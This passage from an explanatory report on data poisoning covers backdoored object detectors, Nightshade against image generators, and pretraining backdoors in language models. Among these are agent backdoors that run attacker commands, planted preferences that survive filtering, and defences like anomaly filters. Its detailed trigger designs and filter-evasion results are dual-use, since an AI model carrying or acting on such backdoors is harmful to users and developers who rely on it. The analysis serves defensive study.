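| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | Not applicable | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

The attack was weaker than the original. With 30% of the images poisoned, the original had succeeded 48.5% of the time on MS COCO and 75.7% on VOC2007, another standard dataset. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that an attacker would have to poison a substantial part of the data, and question whether the attack is practical. At the 40% level, the detector also did so badly on clean images that its owner would probably notice.

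These percentages can amount to fairly few images, though. Even if all 1,456 images had been available for training, 30% would be about 437.

The detectors also misclassified many objects in clean images as military trucks, often at the same rate as in images with the patch. The researchers therefore suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors. They also found no clear relation between the patch's size and the attack's success. An experiment with the same wrong labels and no patch would have separated the effect of the labels from that of the patch.

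This matters for the white band because a self-poisoner cannot supply wrong labels. If the labels caused most of the errors, the study is weak evidence that the patch alone would have worked.

Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary might attach physical patches to vehicles or buildings that it expects the defender to photograph, but they inserted every patch digitally in a corner of the image, whether or not a vehicle was there. The study therefore does not show that an opponent could poison a detector by painting its own vehicles.

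They also argue that a military would notice during testing if a detector failed on a whole class when no patch was present. But if the test pictures show the same parades as the training pictures, every tank in them has the band, and the detector may pass.

### How AutoDetect looks for patches

Liezenga and colleagues also built AutoDetect, which searches a dataset for patches before anyone trains on it. It uses an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary photographs from MS COCO, so it should reconstruct familiar scenery well and an unusual patch badly.

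AutoDetect compares each image with its reconstruction, pixel by pixel. It then averages the error over small squares called slices, normally 25 by 25 pixels in an image of 320 by 320. The slices overlap, so the method checks nearly every position. To learn which errors are normal, it runs the same procedure on a set of clean images and records the mean error μ and the standard deviation σ. If the worst slice in a new image has the error e, AutoDetect flags the image when

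Φ((e − μ) / σ) > t

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is a threshold set by the owner. The researchers recommend at least 0.95, which means that the worst slice has to be more than about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean.

For the main test, the researchers used each image twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch in a random place. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked patched images as more suspicious than clean ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. PAD is an existing method for finding and removing patches, and PaDiM comes from industrial inspection. TRACE checks the trained detector instead of the data, and its scores come from its own publication.

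| Dataset | AutoDetect | PAD | PaDiM | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS COCO | 0.965 | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.924 |
| MilCivVeh | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.538 | Not tested |
| VOC2007 | 0.970 | 0.725 | 0.555 | 0.939 |

Three other inspection methods scored about 0.5 on MS COCO. On VOC2007, AutoDetect classified 95% of the images correctly, compared with at most 83% for a defence published with the original BadDet attack.

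AutoDetect detects small patches poorly because the surrounding pixels dilute the error in the slice. On MS COCO, with the usual 25-pixel slices, its score fell to 0.802 for patches 20 pixels across, 0.527 for 15 pixels and 0.503 for 10. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that such small patches may hardly affect a detector. But in their attacks with 30% of the images poisoned, the highest success rates came from a 15-pixel patch on YOLOv3 and a 10-pixel patch on YOLOv10. These results don't support ignoring small patches, although they don't show that the patches work if wrong labels caused most of the errors.

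AutoDetect's scores also varied with appearance. They were highest on a checkerboard, whose strong contrast is rare in ordinary scenes, and lowest on a picture of a banana with a white border. A dull band of camouflage paint might therefore be harder to find than a bright patch.

The owner also needs clean images to calibrate the method. For MilCivVeh, the researchers used 99, few enough to check by hand. But if the opponent painted the band on every tank, the calibration images would probably show it too, and no filter could use those images alone to distinguish the band from part of the tank. The researchers did not retrain a detector after removing the flagged images, so the study doesn't show how much damage AutoDetect would prevent.

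### Radar, sonar and sound

No published experiment appears to show an opponent planting a feature on its own military equipment and then fooling a detector trained on images that someone else collected of it. Several studies come close. Buhrii (2023), in *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems*, used a known backdoor attack at several strengths against a detector of armoured vehicles in satellite images, but poisoned the training data directly.

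Radar would require a different kind of marking, because radar images depend mainly on shape and material, and ordinary paint hardly changes them. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses a moving aircraft or satellite to build a picture of the ground from radar reflections. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMo-IABA*, report finding no earlier research on backdoors in SAR classifiers. They tested their own backdoor on six kinds of network, using the MSTAR dataset and a collection of ship images. They built the trigger from selected pixels with random noise, so the experiment doesn't show that a physical object could produce it.

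Research on physically deceiving radar concentrates on classifiers that are already in use. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (2023) proposes placing a few reflecting objects near a vehicle to change its radar image. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) illustrates a similar idea with a T-62 tank. An army could in principle leave such reflectors in place while foreign satellites collected training images and then remove them, but neither study tests this.

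There also appears to be no published poisoning experiment on sonar. The nearest work on sound, *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026), uses microphone recordings from road junctions in Melbourne. The dataset has about 9,600 clips, including about 260 of trucks. Dahme relabelled 48 truck recordings, about 26% of those available for training, as cars. The classifier then mistook 95.7% of test trucks for cars. This is ordinary poisoning, because the attacker needs access to the stored labels.

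According to the study, if a class makes up a fraction β of the test data, failing on all of it reduces overall accuracy by at most β. The same limit applies to tanks, so a detector could miss every tank of a rare type that accounts for 1% of the test pictures and lose at most one percentage point of accuracy.

However, there are two reasons to be cautious about the published numbers. Trucks make up about 2.7% of the clips, so missing nearly all of them should reduce accuracy by about 2.6 points if the original model recognised most of them, but the reported accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Either the model improved on other vehicles by the same amount, or it already missed many trucks. The largest attack is also reported to have relabelled 192 trucks, when only about 182 were available for training.

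### Doctrine, sales claims and reported effects

An article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, divides the targets for attacks on an opponent's AI into data, algorithms and computing power, according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. Operations against data include slipping corrupted examples into it and using coatings or emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signatures of another. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists "data pollution" and backdoors.

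These doctrines and proposals show that Chinese military authors have considered attacks on training data, but not that anyone has carried one out. Defense One describes altering vehicle signatures mainly to mislead systems already in use. The same changes could affect training data if the opponent collected images of the altered vehicles, but Defense One doesn't describe a plan to do this.

Published Chinese research on radar also includes attacks on trained models. *Black-box Attack Algorithm for SAR-ATR Deep Neural Networks Based on MI-FGSM* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from an engineering university of the Chinese military, proposes a way to fool SAR classifiers without knowing how they work inside. The attack changes the image the classifier receives and does not alter its training data.

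Chinese companies sell products that could hide or imitate a vehicle. Defense One lists radar reflectors, signature simulators, camouflage against several kinds of sensor, and full-size inflatable decoys with moving parts. These are suppliers' claims, which don't show that the products deceive a particular detector, let alone that they would poison one during training.

The strongest reported effect comes from an exercise in the Gobi Desert. One side set up decoy guns and false signatures of troops and units, and the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting directed fire at them. The second side revealed its own positions by firing and lost more than half of its fire units. The winning commander's account supports the use of decoys against a system in operation, but the exercise involved no training data.

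American proposals also mix the two kinds of attack. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), US Army lawyer Aaron Conti recommends poisoning an adversary's models before a conflict and combining this with camouflage and decoys. But he expects the poison to arrive through hacking or human agents, ideally a compromised engineer. He makes legal and strategic arguments but reports no experiment.

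The US Navy has asked researchers for camouflage that could make a classifier mistake a small car for a tank or the reverse. According to The National Interest's *How China or Russia Could Trick a U.S. Spy Satellite*, the camouflage should work at distances from 300 feet to outer space, and researchers should test it on several classifiers to see whether it fools classifiers in general or only some. The request does not show that anyone has made such camouflage.

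A separate 2022 U.S. Naval Institute article presents data poisoning as a proven danger, but two of its real-world examples involve no poisoning. In one, a model mistook a turtle for a rifle, and in the other, a Tesla steered towards oncoming traffic. Both attacks fooled models that had already finished training.

The same article advises militaries to conceal how and where they collect data. Concealment would make it harder for an opponent to choose which vehicles to mark and when to show them, but it would help less against an army that painted the same band on every tank, since that army wouldn't need to know which pictures the model's owner used.

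## Image generators and language models trained on thinly covered subjects

The maker of an image generator has hundreds of millions of pictures, but they cover so many subjects that it can have few of any particular one, just as an army may have only a few hundred pictures of an opponent's new tank. Text datasets have the same weakness. Developers collect much of this material automatically from the public web, so an attacker can pick a subject that few other people draw or write about and publish examples of it.

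### How few pictures most words have

A text-to-image generator such as Stable Diffusion learns from captioned pictures to make new pictures from written prompts. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) measured how often each noun occurred in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million pictures that developers often use for training. They treated each noun as a concept and found that more than 92% of the concepts each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 pictures. They call this concept sparsity.

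A generator also learns something about dogs from a picture labelled "puppy", so the researchers made a second count that included related words. The table converts their percentages into numbers of pictures for five words that people often use in prompts.

| Concept | Pictures with the word | Pictures with the word or a related one |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 1,320,000 | 10,140,000 |
| Dragon | 294,000 | 624,000 |
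| Fantasy | 240,000 | 282,000 |
| Neon | 144,000 | 5,580,000 |
| Alien | 52,000 | 72,000 |

According to the paper, a concept usually has thousands of pictures. That may be true of rare words, but the popular words in the table have far more. None of them is as scarce as the orchid, of which the marketplace had forty photographs.

### How Nightshade makes its pictures

The simplest way to make a generator draw cats when people ask for dogs is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Shan and colleagues found that 1,000 such pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time. But a program that checks whether captions match their pictures caught 89% of the pairs.

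Nightshade, the researchers' own attack, starts with real photographs of dogs and accurate captions. It then changes each photograph slightly, so that the generator's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, produces nearly the same numbers as it would for a cat. If x is the photograph of the dog, a is a typical picture of a cat, δ is the change and F is the encoder, Nightshade looks for the δ that minimises

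‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(L(δ) − p, 0)

The first term measures the distance between the encoder's outputs for the altered dog image and the cat image. L estimates how visible the change is to a person, and the second term adds a penalty, weighted by α, when L exceeds the limit p.

A person still sees a dog in the poisoned picture, so "dog" is still the right caption. The researchers also tested what happens when the owner replaces every caption with one from a captioning program. The owner then both collects and labels the pictures, as in self-poisoning. The new captions usually still named the poisoned concept or a related one, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points.

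The orchid smuggler could use a blue cloth, but no object placed in front of a camera can make these changes. They also need no trigger, because the damage appears whenever anyone asks for a dog. The attack therefore makes the generator less useful but doesn't open a backdoor.

### How many pictures the attack needs

The researchers trained one generator from scratch on a million pictures and updated three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), with 100,000 new pictures each. They counted the attack as successful when an image classifier identified the generated picture as something other than the requested concept. With 50 poisoned pictures of a concept, the attack succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. On SDXL, it succeeded 85% of the time with 100 poisoned pictures and 96% with 200.

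A hundred poisoned pictures are few compared with the more than 600 million that SDXL was originally trained on, but the update was much smaller. The researchers sampled ten popular prompt words, which appeared in an average of 0.07% of captions. At that rate, 100,000 new pictures would include about 70 clean ones for a given word, so 100 poisoned pictures would make up 59% of the pictures for that word. The existing generators had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 pictures. An owner who updates a model in small batches can therefore make a well-covered subject scarce in the newest data.

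For the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept and related ones, and was about 2% of that number. If the same ratio held for all of LAION-Aesthetic, an attacker would need about 1,400 poisoned pictures for "alien", 12,000 for "dragon" and 200,000 for "night". Nobody has tested the ratio at that scale, but these estimates suggest that the well-known figure of 100 pictures doesn't apply to every subject in every dataset.

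### How the damage spreads

An owner can't avoid the poison by replacing "dog" with "puppy" in users' prompts, as the table shows. It groups concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the numbers SDXL uses to represent words, and gives the share of generated pictures that showed the wrong thing for each group.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
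|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned generators get up to 8% of pictures wrong, so the last row shows no effect. Poisoning "fantasy art" also spoiled pictures for prompts that mentioned only the fantasy painter Michael Whelan, but it did not affect pictures for prompts in Van Gogh's style.

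When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts at once, SDXL also produced poor pictures for unrelated prompts, and its quality scores fell below those of a generator from 2017. But this attack used 100 poisoned pictures per concept, or 25,000 in total, which was a fifth of the data in the update.

### Attempts to remove Nightshade

Shan and colleagues tested several filters on sets of 300 poisoned pictures per concept. One filter removed pictures with an unusually high training error. It caught 47% of the poison, but the 159 pictures it missed kept the attack's success rate within 5 points of its level before filtering. A filter that compared captions with pictures did no better. When a model trained on 500 poisoned pictures was trained further on 200,000 clean ones, the attack still succeeded 84% of the time.

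The researchers have an interest in these results, because they offer Nightshade to artists as a deterrent against companies that take their pictures without permission. Later work is less favourable to such tools. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which protective changes to images became weaker once developers adapted their training or upscaled the pictures. This applies to a group of tools that includes Glaze, which disrupts the copying of an artist's style, so it doesn't show how much of Nightshade's effect survives. But developers have an advantage over time, because they can keep trying new ways to clean the copies they have already collected, and the protection on those copies can't be updated.

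Nightshade had 250,000 downloads in its first five days. The downloads are evidence of artists' interest, but they don't show that any commercial generator has learned a wrong concept.

### The 250-document experiment

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. During post-training, developers then teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

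In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in each document, so anyone who writes a document also writes its labels. Nobody labels the text separately, so only the filters that select documents can keep an attacker's text out of the training data.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents an attacker would need to poison a model. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models of four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents each. Larger models got more clean text, as is usual in practice. The table shows the small share of the standard training run that 250 poisoned documents, or about 420,000 tokens, made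 up for each model size.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens (approx.) | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250 or 500. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by at least 50 after the trigger, and all the models with 250 or more poisoned documents exceeded 200.

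The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning that trained a finished model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Why a fixed number was enough

These results seem to contradict the Nightshade experiments, where the attacker needed more poison when there was more clean data. The results probably differ because of whether any clean data is relevant to what the attacker wants to teach the model.

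The poison share can be worked out for a single phrase as well as for a class. Only the attacker uses the trigger phrase, so gibberish always follows it, and its poison share is 100% however much clean text the dataset contains. The trigger is an empty group, like the pictures with blue cloth before the smuggler arrived.

The phrase still has to appear often enough in training for the model to learn it, which would explain why 100 documents failed. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model may need a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. They also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset some of the dilution.

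Other people have usually written about the subject of a claim an attacker wants to plant, so the training data contains clean passages as well as poisoned ones. If 10,000 clean passages describe a medicine as safe and 250 poisoned ones describe it as dangerous, the poisoned passages make up 2.4% of the total, but they make up 93% if only 20 clean passages exist. The number of documents an attacker needs should therefore depend heavily on how well the web covers the subject. A real model also learns from related text, so these percentages may overstate the attacker's influence.

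The experiment also planted very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive post-training, and they found that further clean training gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

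### Do planted behaviours survive post-training?

Two studies from 2026 tested this, with opposite results for larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then post-trained the models on clean data. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was ordinary text that might occur naturally in the names of a user's folders. The table shows the best results for each trigger, where an attack counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

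| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count success in any of 32 attempts, so they are higher than the risk in a single attempt. If every request were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. The attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens (0.1% of 100 billion), about 240 times as many as the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained. At the lowest rate the researchers tried, about 500,000 tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command.

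The rare string did much worse, although it was also absent from the clean data, like the trigger for gibberish. So an empty group doesn't guarantee success when the planted behaviour is complicated and has to persist through more training. The two triggers were also paired with different kinds of request, which may explain part of the gap.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted preferences in language models, such as one for Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen company than to the same statement with the names swapped. For clean models, this was slightly more than half the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this rate when it made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

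| Model size (parameters) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Here post-training removed more of the effect in larger models, whereas the agent backdoor grew stronger with model size. Perhaps ordinary conversations in the post-training data overwrite a general preference but not a response to a specific trigger. Neither study tested that explanation.

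The preference experiment can be roughly compared with the 250-document attack. At the lowest poisoning rate, the largest model saw about 520,000 poisoned tokens, more than the 420,000 in the 250 documents that made much larger models write gibberish. These tokens moved its preference from 52.5% to 63.7%, and after post-training the poisoned model was only 2.3 points above a clean one. This supports the view that beliefs are harder to plant than responses to a unique phrase. But Graf and colleagues used only well-known names, such as Boeing and Airbus, which the web covers extensively. Comparing a famous pair of companies with an obscure one would be more informative.

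The mathematical theory of how damage grows with the amount of poison is still at an early stage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives formulas for a simplified model but leaves open how they apply to real language models.

### Getting text into the training data

All these experiments put the poison straight into the dataset. An outsider has to publish it and hope that a crawler, the program that collects web pages, picks it up. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on other people's websites:

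- 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments on those pages survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
- 5.5% of the pages that remained passed the filters for language and quality.

Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 0.13% per attempted page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into a dataset. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, and spam protection on real sites would lower the odds. They expect languages with little text online to be more exposed, because an attacker can more easily supply a large share of that text, but they did not measure this.

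Some deliberately bad text has already reached public collections. Opponents of AI run services that feed crawlers false statements, faulty code or endless pages of nonsense. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sources in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Of these, 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service designed to poison models, and the rest came from sites designed mainly to waste crawlers' time. One page of nonsense had also entered FineWeb, a dataset ready for pretraining.

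The researchers also ran Poison Fountain's code through a standard set of filters for training data. About two-thirds of a sample contained errors such as broken logic, yet 93.6% of the code passed, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check the form of a file, not whether the code works. None of this shows that a model has learned from the material.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, reportedly trained on this text and learned a way around its own safety rules. The evidence is an account that Pliny co-wrote, which is weaker than an independent test.

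### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material. The American Sunlight Project estimates that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

Researchers at the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network may be writing for machines. They call this "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and reported that 33% of the answers repeated them.

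A chatbot may repeat such a story because the story was in its training data and changed its weights, which would be poisoning. Or it may search the web when someone asks a question and base its answer on the pages it finds. In that case the model hasn't changed, and the story disappears from its answers once the search stops returning those pages. News coverage has confused the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes a NewsGuard statement about "retrieved data".

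*LLMs grooming or data voids*, an audit published by the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, supports the second explanation. In April 2025 the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that identified a story as disinformation among those that repeated it. The table shows which questions led to the citations.

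| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Very specific claims from Pravda sites | 160 | 20 (13%) |

The researchers attribute this to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a subject returns Pravda because there is little else to find. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, the citations would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

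That last inference is doubtful. Poisoned training data should also have its strongest effect on obscure subjects, where it makes up most of the training data on the subject, so both explanations predict roughly the same results. The citations are better evidence for live search, since they show that the chatbot had found the page. Asking the same questions with web search switched off would distinguish the two explanations much more clearly. The audit was also small and could not rule out that the chatbots had hallucinated some of the false answers.

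*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose, so finding a void doesn't rule out manipulation. Lawfare describes how propagandists repeat a story across fringe sites until it reaches search results and then chatbots. Like a self-poisoning attacker, they pick a subject with little competing coverage, but their material works without any retraining.

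### Learning from users

Pages that a chatbot retrieves can still become training data if the company trains on the chatbot's conversations. Users can also influence that training directly through what they write, as users of Microsoft's Tay did, or how they rate the answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common post-training method, starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Someone who influences the comparisons can therefore influence every later answer that the reward model scores.

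Souly and colleagues cite two studies from 2023. In one, Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor by poisoning these comparisons. In the other, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, 100 poisoned examples of instructions and answers were enough to give chosen phrases negative associations. These experiments show that this kind of training can give a model a backdoor, but they start with the attacker's examples already in the dataset, so they don't show that ordinary users could plant one by clicking on ratings.

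Users who tried to poison a language model with misleading ratings would find it easier on a subject that rarely comes up, because a few such ratings could outnumber the honest ones. This would be ordinary poisoning, since a user who rates answers dishonestly is writing false labels. The attack would be self-poisoning if the user supplied only the conversations and the company's own reviewers judged them correctly.

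### Poison that readers cannot find

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned training data that gives reviewers almost nothing to recognise and reject. They instructed one language model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or showed any detectable liking for it. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as the statement that Charlotte Brontë wrote *Jane Eyre*.

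Other models fine-tuned on these answers nevertheless began to name the favoured subject when asked for their favourite country or religion. In a test on three further models, the favoured subject appeared in 6% to 96% of answers, compared with none of the answers from models trained on clean data.

The researchers tried 11 defences that inspect or rewrite the training data, and none reliably removed the effect. One defence used a language model to look for suspicious answers, and that model was told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. Another used a different model to rewrite every answer. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison tried to distinguish clean answers from four kinds of poisoned ones, but it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

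But the attacker must poison a large share of the data. In the main experiments, every answer was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean answers, 2,000 poisoned ones among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the attack depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their absolute number. Souly and colleagues had found the reverse for trigger phrases. A likely reason is that every clean answer teaches the model to respond without the hidden preference, whereas none of the clean documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained the trigger.

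The attack is therefore poorly suited to someone who scatters text across the web. It is more dangerous to a company that lacks examples for a narrow task and gets its whole fine-tuning set from one outside supplier. Audits of the finished model, such as questioning it about its loyalties, sometimes detected the preference, but they worked less well when the preference appeared only after a secret phrase.

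## Defences when clean examples are few

Most defences against poisoning need clean examples, either to learn what normal data looks like or to outweigh the poison. The orchid marketplace has only forty clean photographs against the smuggler's sixty, so a defence that works on a class of 5,000 may fail or even do harm here. The marketplace can defend itself when it collects photographs, and before, during and after training.

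### Recording where examples come from

*AI Data Security* (2025) is joint guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners abroad, announced in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). It advises owners to record where each example came from and every change anyone makes to it, in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. It also recommends hashes, short codes computed from a file that change if the file does.

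Hashes stop an attacker who swaps a file after a curator has listed it. According to the guidance, such a swap can be cheap, since buying enough expired domains to poison one large image collection might cost $60. But a hash doesn't expose the smuggler's photographs, because the blue cloth was already there when the smuggler took them.

The record of sources is more useful. If a moderator suspects one orchid listing, the marketplace can look up the seller's other photographs and remove them regardless of what they show, which no filter based on appearance can do.

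For data from the open web, the guidance suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to control many sites. This works for subjects that many people photograph, but a newly protected orchid may appear on only a few botanists' pages. The rule would then reject much of the genuine material, while the smuggler could post copies of its own pictures on several sites.

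### Limits, waiting periods and a trusted set

An owner can limit how many examples it accepts from any one source, as WAPP's trust filtering did with web addresses. With a limit of five photographs per seller, the smuggler needs twelve accounts to supply its sixty. But the limit can make poisoning easier if it also applies to genuine sources. Suppose the forty clean photographs came from two botanical gardens, twenty from each. The limit would leave ten of them, and the smuggler could restore its 60% share with fifteen photographs from three accounts. The owner can reduce this risk by exempting sources it has verified.

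A waiting period gives the owner time to notice poison before training on it. NSA guidance gives the example of Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can edit pages just before a copy is made, and by one estimate, this could poison up to 6.5% of the site. The guidance recommends copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them.

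But according to the guidance, reviewers may miss edits that look valid to people and still affect a model. The smuggler's listings really do show the orchid, so more time to check them may not help. A delay would help if the smuggler stopped using the cloth too early, because the marketplace could then add photographs of orchids on bare tables before it retrained. Meanwhile, the marketplace would have to keep using a model that can barely recognise the plant.

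The most valuable addition is a trusted set of examples whose origin the owner has verified independently of the attacker. The marketplace could photograph orchids from customs seizures against many backgrounds. Twenty such pictures would lower the poison share only from 60% to 50%, but the model would also train on orchids in settings the smuggler didn't choose.

NSA also recommends outnumbering poison with clean data when few examples are poisoned, and suggests data augmentation as one way to do it. If the marketplace makes ten versions of each of the twenty trusted pictures, it has 200 trusted images alongside the original hundred, and the poison share falls to 20%. Augmenting every orchid photograph equally would leave the share unchanged. The 200 trusted images still show only twenty scenes, so they are less useful than 200 separate photographs.

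### Filters that remove unusual examples

Under the guidance, owners should look for anomalies before every training run, as AutoDetect did with patches. A simpler filter turns each picture into a list of numbers, calculates the average for each class and removes the pictures furthest from their class's average.

To see how this depends on the poison share, suppose the orchid photographs differ only in whether they show the cloth, so that we can place every clean picture at 0 on a line and every poisoned one at 1. If the poison share is s, the average is also at s, so a poisoned picture is 1 − s from the average and a clean one is s from it.

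At a 10% share, the poisoned pictures are nine times as far from the mean as the clean ones, so the filter removes them first. At 60%, the poisoned pictures are 0.4 away and the clean ones 0.6, so the filter removes the clean ones first. Using the median makes this worse, because it resists extreme values only when they are a minority. With the poisoned pictures in the majority, the median is at 1 and their distance from it is zero.

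Spectral signatures is a more sophisticated filter. The owner trains a model on the suspect data and records how one of its later layers responds to each picture. For each class, the filter subtracts the average response μ and finds the direction v in which the responses vary most. A picture with response r then gets the score

((r − μ) · v)²

The filter removes the highest-scoring pictures, typically 1.5 times as many as the owner expects to be poisoned. In the simplified orchid class, v is the direction that separates pictures with the cloth from those without it, and the scores are easy to calculate.

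| Poison share | Score of a poisoned picture | Score of a clean picture | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | Poisoned |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | Poisoned |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | Clean |

If the marketplace expects 20 of the 100 pictures to be poisoned, the filter removes 30 clean ones, leaving 10 clean and 60 poisoned, which raises the poisoned share from 60% to 86%. If the marketplace correctly expects 60, the filter removes 90 pictures, including all 40 clean ones, and the remaining 10 all show the cloth.

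Activation clustering uses the same recorded responses. It divides each class into two groups of similar pictures and, in its simplest form, treats the smaller group as poison. If a class contains sixty poisoned pictures and forty clean ones, it deletes the clean group.

A person might do better with the same information. Someone who compared the two groups would probably notice that one was full of blue cloth, and a small class of a hundred pictures takes only a few minutes to check by hand.

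These filters can also discard rare examples when nobody has poisoned anything. If four of the forty clean photographs show the orchid out of flower, a filter that removes the most unusual 10% may remove those four. A filter that removes the most unusual 1% of the whole dataset of a million pictures would discard 10,000, which could include all forty orchids.

### Rejecting examples that lower accuracy

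RONI, the filter that did little against StingRay's poisoned Android apps, checks new examples one at a time. The owner trains one model on a small trusted set and a second on the same set plus the new example. If the second model does noticeably worse on test pictures, the owner rejects the example. Checking a hundred photographs therefore takes about a hundred extra training runs.

A photograph of a real orchid on blue cloth will probably pass. If the test pictures come from the same listings, learning to recognise the cloth improves the score. If they come from elsewhere, a single photograph may change the score too little to measure.

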